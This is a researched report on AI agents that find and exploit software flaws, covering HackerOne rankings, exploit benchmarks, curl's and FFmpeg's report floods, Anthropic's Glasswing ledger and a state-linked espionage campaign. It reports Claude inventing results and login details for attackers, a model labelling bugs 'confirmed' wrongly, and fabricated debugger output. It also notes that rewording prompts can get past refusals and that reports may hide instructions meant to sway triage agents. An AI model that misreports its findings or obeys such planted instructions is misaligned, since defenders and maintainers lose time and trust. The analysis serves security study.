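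XBOW's earnings were low for a top-ranked user. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* puts them at less than $40,000 from February 2024, when XBOW opened its account, to early 2026. HackerOne's highest-earning researcher made about $1.08 million in a year. At the average bounty of $1,090, $40,000 is about 37 bounties, so most of the 433 accepted reports probably earned nothing. XBOW says that unpaid disclosure programmes handled most of the 303 triaged reports. De Moor acknowledged in 2025 that the agent cost more to run than it had earned.

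XBOW's paid reports were of middling importance. CyberScoop gives it a "reputation score of around 17", which is almost certainly the figure that HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* calls Impact, the average number of points per bounty on a scale from 0 to 50. It can't be XBOW's total reputation, because 433 accepted reports are worth about 3,000 points before any bounties. A bounty slightly below a programme's average earns 15 points, and one above the average earns at least 25. By this measure, XBOW's paid findings were typically a little below average for the programmes that bought them. The score excludes unpaid reports.

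HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, saw mainly the kinds of flaw that automatic tools can find on XBOW's profile. De Moor disagreed and promised examples of more complex findings. XBOW had already named one substantial discovery, a previously unknown flaw affecting more than 2,000 machines that ran Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect, which employees use to connect to their company's network remotely.

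Dolan-Gavitt, posting on Hacker News as moyix, told readers who feared a flood of invented reports that every XBOW report came with a working demonstration of the flaw. Such demonstrations are good evidence that the flaws were real, but they do not show how hard the flaws were to find.

The commenter who had called HackerOne a numbers game also thought the result mattered, because the internet has many simple flaws, experts prefer more interesting work, and a tool that finds the simple ones cheaply would be valuable. Al-Sibai's *AI Seizes Top Spot on Leaderboard for White Hat Hackers* quotes de Moor as saying that a manual penetration test costs about $18,000 on average and can take weeks. XBOW did not publish its cost per flaw, so outsiders can't tell whether its agent was cheaper than a manual test in 2025.

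The objection about easy targets also matters less when judging what attackers could do, because a criminal who doesn't mind which website they break into would choose badly defended ones too. XBOW's record is good evidence that an agent could find and demonstrate simple flaws across many live websites without seeing their code, but weak evidence about what it could do against well-defended ones.

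### A separate ranking for companies

Many critics thought it unfair to rank a company against individuals. XBOW had a staff of specialists and, by Al-Sibai's account, $117 million from investors. Prins accepted the point, telling CyberScoop that XBOW stood apart because it was a company with several people behind it, not just because it used AI, which many individuals on HackerOne also use.

In July 2025, Prins promised in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* to split the ranking, and HackerOne did so on 5 August. The new lists separate individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives", according to HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*. HackerOne has since introduced business accounts, and its *Help Center* calls their holders Commercial Community Members.

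XBOW stopped trying to climb the ranking that same month. Waisman wrote that the company would concentrate on testing customers' software before release, and would use HackerOne mainly to try out experimental features.

*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out that individuals still led the rankings in early 2026, although models had improved a great deal. It argues that AI companies should have dominated by then if XBOW's first place had meant what the public thought it did. But XBOW had largely stopped competing, and HackerOne had moved companies to a separate list. The individuals at the top were also using AI. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 67% of researchers said they used AI or automation tools.

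### What people still do better

Later evidence from the marketplace supports the view that AI made routine reports easier to produce. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports through its HackerOne programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined (Elastic, 2026). It built AI agents to sort them, at about $2 per report. The agents' decisions matched those of Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes.

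In November 2026 HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview that AI was good at finding familiar types of flaw in large numbers but less reliable than people when a flaw depended on how a business works (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). Her examples were a refund process that someone can abuse, an approval step that someone can skip, and several apparently harmless features that together let an attacker take over an account. She said people were also better at judging which flaws mattered to the organisation, but declined to predict how long this advantage would last.

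Her examples resemble the flaws that XBOW's validators could not check in 2025, because checking them requires knowing what the business intended. That makes her account plausible, though HackerOne sells access to human researchers and so benefits if they remain useful. She expected routine flaws to pay less as automatic tools made them easier to find. But total payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. HackerOne pays for valid flaws whether or not the researcher used AI, so the increase does not show how much of the work people did themselves.

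## Controlled experiments: from known flaws to working exploits

Google did not say how many of Big Sleep's runs failed, and XBOW chose which HackerOne programmes to test. A controlled experiment avoids both problems because researchers choose the tasks in advance, run each system on all of them and count failures as well as successes. A fixed set of such tasks is called a benchmark. Researchers have to know where the flaws are to grade the results, so most benchmarks use flaws that someone has already found and fixed.

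Scores also depend heavily on what the researchers tell the system. An agent given a description of the flaw usually has a much easier task than one that has to find it.

### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues published an early experiment, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They tested ten models on 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. Their agent was only 91 lines of code and could use a web browser, a terminal and web search. Given the public description of each flaw and five tries, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15. It succeeded in 40% of single runs. The other nine models exploited none. Two standard vulnerability scanners also found none, though the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws.

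Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the flaws but exploited only one. The descriptions therefore probably helped with the attack as well as the search, although Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it.

The average run cost $3.52, which comes to $8.80 per success at a 40% success rate. The researchers compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming the expert would need half an hour. That may be too short, since researchers in a later study of web flaws needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw, although this included setting up the software.

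The experiment had other weaknesses:

- The set was small, and five of the 15 flaws were cross-site scripting, the type that dominated agents' reports on HackerOne.
- The agent could search the web, so it might have found an exploit that someone else had published. The researchers did not report checking for this. Memory is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended.
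- The researchers judged success by hand and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish their prompt, which made the result harder for outsiders to repeat.

### XBOW's 104 tasks

In August 2024 XBOW published a comparison between its agent and five professional penetration testers. The company had first used existing benchmarks, but its founder, Oege de Moor, explains in Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* that he suspected models were repeating answers from their training data. XBOW therefore paid security firms to write 104 new tasks, each requiring the tester to break into a web application and retrieve a hidden string.

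The agent and the best human tester, Federico Muttis, who had more than 20 years of experience, each solved 85% of the tasks. The next best tester solved 59%, and the five testers together solved 87.5%. Muttis did best on the hardest tasks, with the agent second, and the agent beat everyone on the easy and medium ones.

The agent finished in 28 minutes, while the people had 40 hours. The agent's time works out to about 16 seconds for each of the 104 tasks, so XBOW almost certainly ran many at once. Another AI tester later averaged 42 minutes per task on the same set, according to its developers' *benchmark results*. The comparison with people is still relevant to what attackers could do, since they can also run many copies of an agent. But XBOW did not publish what the run cost.

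### CVE-Bench and the problem of grading

In March 2025 a group that included several of the GPT-4 researchers published a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). It used 40 flaws in web applications, all rated critical. Software checked whether an agent had done any of eight kinds of damage, such as reading private files, changing a database or logging in as the administrator. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and had five tries.

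The best agent exploited 13% of the flaws when given their descriptions, according to the paper's summary, but the main text gives 25%. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that used the benchmark, lists 12.5% with descriptions and 10% without, which supports the lower figure.

One of the three agents did better without the descriptions of the flaws than with them. Zhu and colleagues found that, without a description, it sometimes attacked an easier flaw that they had not chosen for the test. In one case it broke in through a payroll system's login form, although the described flaw was on another page. Either flaw would be useful to an attacker, but such a success does not show that the agent could exploit the harder one.

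Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 of the 40 tasks, and a June 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko lists 93.1% for GPT-5.5. The size of the increase is uncertain because the original grading was too generous. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that correcting it reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. That reduction is larger than any score in the original paper, so it must have been measured on other runs. The GPT-5.3-Codex score is from the first version of the test, without those corrections.

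Grading errors are common in tests of agents. The same audit found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline customer service test, because some requests were impossible and the grader accepted an empty answer.

### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, compared three jobs on the same software. They set up 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which people had received bounties of $10 to $30,485. In the first job, the agent had to find a flaw without a description and write an attack that worked on the current version but failed on a patched one. An attack that visibly damaged the system, for example by making its server unavailable, also counted. In the second job, the agent got the bounty report and had to exploit that flaw. In the third, it had to fix the flaw. Agents had up to three tries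 at each task:

| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Researchers' own agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Every agent was far worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The software around the model also made a large difference. Using o3, Codex patched 90% of the flaws while the researchers' own agent patched 35%, possibly because Codex has special tools for editing code. The patching scores are probably too high, since the researchers judged patches by automatic tests, and many wrong patches had passed such tests in the experiment on the AI Cyber Challenge flaws.

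Without help, the eight agents together found flaws worth $9,700 in bounties, counting a flaw once for each agent that found it. When the researchers told them only the type of weakness, the total rose to $18,705. The standard list of weakness types has fewer than 1,000 entries, so a system with enough money could try each one in turn.

Some failures were refusals. Codex with o3 refused to continue in 14.1% of cases, while the researchers' own agent, using the same model, refused in 0.37%. That agent's prompt described it as a security expert working on a bug bounty. A low score can therefore partly reflect a model's safety training, which an attacker may be able to get around by rewording the prompt.

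### CyberGym: 1,507 past flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the 2025 benchmarks, tests a narrower skill. It uses 1,507 memory-safety flaws and similar errors that Google's OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write a proof of vulnerability. The proof counts if it crashes the old version but not the patched one. The typical project has about 387,000 lines of code, so finding the flaw is difficult even with the description.

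In the main test, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with a lot of reasoning. The agents did best when a very short input could cause the crash. In about two thirds of the tasks, the known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes, and two of the models succeeded on only about 10% of these. Without a description of the flaws, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of them.

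The agents also found 34 new flaws. They found nine of them by accident, when inputs they wrote to reproduce old flaws also crashed the latest version of the program. These flaws had existed for at least 969 days on average, although OSS-Fuzz tests the same projects continuously.

The other 25 came from a deliberate search of 431 projects, which contained 1,748 programs to test. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 new flaws by hand, or about one for every 80 programs. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and found seven new flaws, four of which GPT-5 also found. Wang and colleagues argued that the benchmark predicts real ability, because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on both old and new flaws, but two models are too few to establish this.

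Scores on the main test, in which the agent has a description, have risen since:

| Date | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 with high reasoning, 300 tasks | 22.0% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 28% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Later in 2026 | Several companies' systems | above 90% |

Better models account for only part of the increase. depthfirst, a security company that has worked on the benchmark, writes in *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* that Anthropic attributed Sonnet 4.5's improvement over the original results to better software around the model. Scores are also close to the test's practical limit. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that some of the remaining failures come from faulty descriptions or mismatched crash records, so the difference between 90% and 95%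 may mean little.

A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), tests the whole process from finding a flaw to patching it.

### What separates a crash from an exploit

A high CyberGym score means a system can make flawed programs crash, which is several steps short of an attack. *ExploitBench* (2026) calls exploitation "a ladder, not a single outcome". A crash shows that the program accessed the wrong memory. The attacker must then gain some control over which memory the program reads or changes, and use that control to run code or open files.

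Modern systems add protections against each step. One places the program's code and data at random addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where they are. Another puts a secret value next to sensitive data and stops the program if the value changes. A sandbox limits what a program can do even after an attacker takes it over.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents can turn a crash into an exploit. Its 898 tasks were based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. The agent started with an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to retrieve a secret it could reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second agent checked that the first had used the intended flaw.

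With the standard protections off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 (2%). Turning the protections on reduced success substantially but not to zero.

Most of the 520 tasks on ordinary programs came from CyberGym's collection. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of them, compared with its 83% on CyberGym itself, even though this time it was given the crashing input at the start. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had reached 48.5% on ExploitGym and written 948 exploits for Linux, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*.

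### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

In January 2026, before ExploitGym appeared, Sean Heelan tested whether agents could write exploits for an unpublished flaw. His earlier o3 experiment had stopped at describing a flaw. An agent he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 found the new flaw, a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents could not have memorised an exploit for it or found one online, so the test avoids one of the main doubts raised about the GPT-4 experiment.

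Heelan gave the flaw to agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in six scenarios with different protections and goals, such as writing a file or connecting to an outside server. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Software tested whether each exploit had done something that QuickJS normally cannot do.

Most scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan allowed each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. For the hardest scenario, he combined several modern protections and removed all of QuickJS's access to files and the operating system. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens, which cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so he estimated the true cost at closer to $150.

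He cautioned that QuickJS is much simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, with less than a tenth of the code. He also noted that the agents did not discover a new way to break any of the protections. The complete exploits were new, but the agents used known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do.

ExploitGym's results on V8 suggest that the first caveat mattered. Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one Heelan used, exploited 2 of the 185 V8 flaws, GPT-5.4 exploited 15, and Mythos Preview exploited 38. Success on QuickJS therefore did not mean that Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 could routinely exploit a major browser's engine, at least within two hours.

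### Whether computing will replace hackers

Heelan concluded that people should prepare for the "industrialisation" of hacking. He expects that a government's or criminal group's ability to write exploits will soon depend on how many tokens it can process rather than how many skilled hackers it employs. For this to happen, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, and software must quickly and accurately check whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both conditions. The attacker can copy the target program, try thousands of ideas in private and use only the one that works.

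Heelan's evidence was that he could keep solving harder scenarios by spending more, until his budget became the limit, but this came from one flaw in one small program. The ExploitGym figures show that the choice of model can matter more than the amount spent. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task and Opus 4.6 about $22, yet GPT-5.5 produced eight times as many exploits. Heelan also wrote that extra computing helps only if the model is already good enough to learn from its failures.

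Success also depends on the target. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), agents had to produce building blocks of an exploit without an example. The best combination of agent and model succeeded on 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only 1 of 20 Windows tasks. One likely reason is that Linux's source code is public. If so, more computing power would help less against software whose source code the attacker cannot read.

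Heelan was less sure that his argument applied to intrusions, in which an attacker enters a network, moves between its machines and steals data without being noticed. The attacker has to do some of the searching inside the real network, where one wrong move can alert the defenders and end the operation, so buying more attempts may not help much.

He compared this with the work of the engineers who keep a company's online services running. An agent doing that job cannot experiment freely either, since one mistake might delete the main database. Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated this work. He suggested watching for one, because models that could do it could probably also carry out much of an intrusion. He considered automated intrusions possible but less certain than automated exploit writing.

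Testers therefore measure the two abilities separately. The British government's AI Security Institute uses single hacking challenges as well as simulated networks for attacks with many steps. Results on such tests vary widely. In Doroshenko's June 2026 list, GPT-5.5 passed 93% of OpenAI's simulated-network tests, while the best model on CyScenarioBench, which also tests longer attacks, averaged 37%. A simulation can be restarted after a mistake, so a high score may overstate what an agent could do against a real network with people defending it.

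### Memorised answers, old flaws and small budgets

A model may do well on a benchmark because it saw the answers in training. CyberGym checked for this by comparing each model's scores on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones, so memory seems not to have helped it. GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. With only 142 newer flaws, that drop could be chance, but it could also be a real effect of memory. The collection ends in April 2025, so it can't be used to repeat the check on models whose training data extends past that date.

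XBOW's tasks have the same problem. They were new in August 2024, but XBOW published them the following month. The AI tester that averaged 42 minutes per task solved 100 of the 104. Its developers removed hints from the tasks, but they could not remove anything a model had already memorized.

Models appear less capable on tests that include private tasks. In BB Arena's November 2026 ranking, *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, the leading model solved 22 of 100 web tasks, some of which were private. The low score may partly reflect that models had less chance to memorize the answers, but the agents also get no source code or hints and must prove four successive stages of an attack before a task counts. BB Arena sells practice tasks for training AI, so it benefits if models appear to have much left to learn.

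Past flaws are also an unrepresentative sample. Fuzzers had already found every flaw in CyberGym, so the benchmark contains none that fuzzers miss, where a language model might add the most. It leaves out flaws that never cause a crash, too. Heelan thought that tests on old flaws and artificial puzzles gave no indication of whether a model could find and exploit new flaws in well-defended software.

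Few of these tests count false reports. An agent can submit wrong answers on CyberGym until one works, but a maintainer who received them as bug reports would have to read them all. depthfirst has called for benchmarks to report the number of false positives for each confirmed flaw.

Small budgets, by contrast, make the results understate what agents can do. CVE-Bench's agents had 30 steps per attempt and cost less than $2 per task. Testing a model on all of CyberGym cost about $3,000, or roughly $2 per task. The run that solved Heelan's hardest scenario cost about $50, roughly 25 times as much. The low scores of 2025 therefore show what agents could do cheaply, and a determined attacker could have spent much more on a single valuable target.

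## Field evidence: what maintainers received and what attackers did

Benchmarks leave out most of the worthless reports that AI can produce, but software maintainers receive them. Few maintainers have documented these reports as fully as Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl. Curl is a program and library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Stenberg has criticised AI loudly but has also praised the AI tools that helped him.

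### Invented flaws

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that anyone reporting a flaw to curl had to state whether they had used AI, and that he would instantly ban people who sent "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. He compared the volume of these reports to an attack meant to overwhelm the project. Willison (2025) reproduced the announcement, in which Stenberg also wrote that curl had yet to see one valid security report made with AI help.

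*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described one report from that month. The sender claimed to have found a new attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that browsers use. The report included a proof of concept, set-up instructions and debugger output. But it named a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

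Debugger output used to be fairly good evidence of a crash, because the easiest way to get it was to run the program. Now a language model can write a convincing imitation in seconds. Google's researchers avoided this problem in Naptime by having a separate program check that the crash had happened, but a maintainer who receives a report from a stranger has to try to reproduce the crash.

### The first accurate reports

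Three months later, on 11 August 2025, the Big Sleep team reported a real flaw in curl, now CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg called this the first report to curl in which someone seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem correctly. He could not tell how much of the work the AI had done.

In September, Joshua Rogers, a security researcher new to the curl project, correctly described a second flaw, in an old login method for file transfers. The feature was broken in another way, so no attacker could have reached the flaw, and it did not become a CVE. The maintainers removed the feature. About a week later, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that builds AI tools for finding flaws, reported a third flaw, which the maintainers confirmed as a vulnerability.

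Rogers also sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, which he had found mostly with ZeroPath's AI tool. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from it. He later sent lists of 47 and 158 more, and Fort sent about 20, for a total of over 400. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison quotes Stenberg calling the first list "truly awesome findings", although Stenberg expected only one or two security flaws in it. Most of the problems were ordinary mistakes, such as mixed-up variables and small memory leaks, one of which had been in the code for over a decade.

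These results surprised Stenberg because curl already used several static analysis tools and OSS-Fuzz, and its developers fixed everything those tools reported. He thought the AI tools found bugs the others had missed mainly because they read all the source code without building it. Older analysers need a working build, and people can build curl with so many combinations of operating systems and optional libraries that those analysers had never checked much of the code.

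They also compared the code with its comments and with protocol specifications. In one case, a comment said callers could leave out an argument, but the program would have crashed if they had. In another, the code violated the telnet protocol. A conventional analyser can't make these comparisons unless someone has written a rule for them.

Stenberg called the tools an evolution rather than a revolution, since curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release.

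### How bad and good reports rose together

Bad reports kept arriving alongside the good ones. In November, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* that curl was receiving more reports than ever and confirming a smaller share of them than in many years. In his talk a few months later, he estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. He also said that AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs that every other method had missed.

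Suppose a project receives 60 reports a year, 10 of which describe real flaws. AI then adds 340 more reports, six of them real. The project now learns of 16 flaws instead of 10, but its maintainers have to read an average of 25 reports to find each one, up from six.

Before language models, writing a plausible report took effort, which discouraged people with weak evidence. Chatbots removed most of that effort, but maintainers still had to do just as much work to check each report. Curl also paid between $500 and $10,000 for a valid report, which gave people a reason to submit one even when their evidence was weak. According to Stenberg, many of them sincerely believed that ChatGPT would find a security problem if they asked it for one.

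Rogers had tried most of the AI scanners on the market, both on code with known flaws and on open-source projects, so he knew what his tools could do. In *Retrospective*, he explains that he chose curl because it was famous for denouncing AI reports, which gave him good reason not to send rubbish. His tools also had access to the source code, whereas whoever sent the HTTP/3 report had evidently not checked that the function existed.

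Even so, only about a quarter of Rogers's first list led to a fix. The maintainers rejected some items as false and many others as too minor to fix. They could still get through the list in a few days because few of the reports were complete nonsense, and he had presented them as possible problems, not as proven attacks.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

Stenberg's early attempts did not stop the bad reports. When he began asking reporters whether they had used AI, they admitted it in the first three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open a new account the next day. Shaming reporters in public helped a little. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, but a few days later Stenberg wrote that early data suggested this might not make much difference.

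Curl had also left HackerOne for GitHub, which Stenberg soon considered a mistake. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, as he explained in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026).

By May the reports had improved. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg wrote that security researchers were now using AI well and sending many good reports, which he called "high quality chaos". Over eight to ten months, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

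He was less impressed by Anthropic's Mythos model, which someone with access had run on curl for him. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

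Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos was mainly marketing. One scan of one program is weak evidence for that, especially since, as he acknowledged, earlier AI tools had already removed the easier bugs. But his result shows that a model's own label of "confirmed" can be very unreliable, even when the model is one of the strongest available.

People kept finding flaws in curl. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a release that would fix 22, one of them only the third high-severity flaw since 2021. Curl had published 188 CVEs in its history by May, and the October release would bring its total of security fixes from 215 to 237. If the two totals count the same thing, the number grew by a quarter in about five months. AI probably explains much of that growth, but Stenberg did not say how people had found the 22 flaws.

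Accurate reports also take time to handle. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and Stenberg wrote that they felt relieved within days because they could work on curl again. Since 26 October, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Anyone can now help fix these flaws, but attackers can also read about them before a fix exists.

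### FFmpeg's delayed release

Accurate reports had already been a problem for FFmpeg's maintainers a year earlier. On 6 August 2025, two days after Google announced Big Sleep's batch of 20 flaws, Niedermayer (2025) told fellow developers that a surge of new issues was affecting the release schedule. OSS-Fuzz listed 57 open issues in FFmpeg, 17 of them security vulnerabilities, and new ones were arriving faster than before. He said Big Sleep's fully AI-generated reports had recently added to the surge, which was one factor in the delay of version 8.0.

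His figures covered only issues from OSS-Fuzz, so Big Sleep may have been a small part of the load. He did not complain that Big Sleep's reports were wrong. A correct report still needs someone to understand the flaw, write a fix and test it, and FFmpeg had too few people to do this as quickly as Google's systems could find flaws.

AISLE reported 21 security problems in FFmpeg in late July 2026 and seven more in August, six of which had severity scores of high or critical. One had been in the code since 2007. Google and Anthropic had both searched FFmpeg earlier that year, which suggests that a search by one capable system leaves many flaws for another to find. AISLE sells its tool and chose which results to publicise, but it linked each August flaw to the change that fixed it, so outsiders can check those.

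Most of these flaws were in rarely used parts of FFmpeg. A high severity score means a successful attack could do serious damage, but it doesn't show how many users run the affected code. Rogers, who had sent curl the lists the year before, handled the reports for AISLE. AISLE says its AI has found more than 350 CVEs in 12 months, in projects including OpenSSH and Wireshark.

### What it costs to sort reports

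Companies face the same flood of reports but can pay for help. Elastic received about 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 600 to 850 in a full year before. In *Agents vs. agents*, the company estimates that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. Reading all 1,390 by hand would take 695 to 1,390 hours, or roughly four to nine months of full-time work for one person. Elastic's AI agents could process them for about $2 each, or under $3,000 in total.

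The agents reject about 70% of reports after reading them, for at most $1.15 each. For some of the rest, they set up a copy of the affected software on a temporary machine and follow the reporter's steps. This costs up to $4.90 more and confirms the flaw about half the time. Some attempts fail because the reporter tested an old version and Elastic had already fixed the flaw.

The agents agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time, but most reports are invalid, so an agent that rejected every report would also agree with the engineers more than half the time. A stricter test is the share of reports recommended for acceptance by the agents that engineers had also accepted. In a sample of 300 older reports, that share was 68%, up from 52% before Elastic refined its rules.

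At Elastic, a person makes the final decision on every report, partly because a report can contain hidden instructions meant to make the AI agent raise its severity rating or approve a bounty. In over 30% of cases, early versions of the agents also adopted the reporter's description without checking it.

### Anthropic's ledger and the wait for fixes

Anthropic keeps the largest public record of AI-found flaws. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and lists some of the results in a public ledger. Flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products do not appear there.

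VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a critical review of that record by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and put 7,349 of them in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

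| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

About 4% of the findings that had reached maintainers were marked "fixed". Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total but only 15 fixes.

However, the count of 217 leaves out many fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 findings as patched, whether or not the maintainers had replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported, so most were still unpatched even by this count. Garrity himself had tracked 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Some duplicates may also be flaws that maintainers fixed after someone else reported them.

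Reviewing candidate flaws before they reach maintainers is also a bottleneck. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It therefore offered projects a free scanner and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything and agreed to do the checking themselves.

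Anthropic reports a true-positive rate, the share of findings that were real, of 94.2%. Cornelißen points out that this rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total. The findings counted as real also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix.

Curl's experience was much worse than that rate would suggest. By early November, Stenberg had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. That is about one in four, which is better than the one in six he remembered from before the flood of AI reports, and far better than one in 20 or 30, though VulnCheck treats the result as evidence against the scanner. The sample is small. Curl is also unusually well tested, so a higher share of a scanner's findings would probably be real in other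 programs.

### A state-linked espionage campaign

Evidence about attackers is much scarcer and often comes from AI companies monitoring their own customers. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its agent Claude Code to break into organisations. The company described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

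Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack and deciding which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude's share of the time was at least 86%, but the person's few minutes included the decision to attack, so share of the work is a poor measure of control.

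Claude's reports to the attackers often exaggerated its findings and sometimes contained invented results. They included login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check these claims, just as curl's maintainers had to check the reports they received. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

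The attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools. Anthropic wrote that Claude discovered and exploited vulnerabilities in the targets' systems, but did not describe any of them as a zero-day in widely used software. The campaign is therefore evidence that an agent could carry out much of an intrusion, the kind of operation Heelan was less sure AI could automate, but not that attackers were using AI to find zero-days in widely used software, as Big Sleep had.

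Security experts questioned the 80% to 90% figure. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* cites Dan Tentler, a security company's co-founder, among the sceptics. Their doubts are hard for outsiders to settle because Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other defenders could look for, and did not explain exactly what it counted as tactical work. It inferred the AI's independence partly from the speed of the requests, which reached several per second. Nobody types that fast, so the speed is good evidence that software was running the operation, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model decided for itself.

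Anthropic had mixed motives, too. Admitting that spies had used its product was embarrassing, but the account also advertised Claude's abilities and recommended AI for defence. The basic claim that attackers used Claude in real intrusions is credible because Anthropic could see their requests, but the exact percentage is less trustworthy.

### What the share of exploited flaws can show

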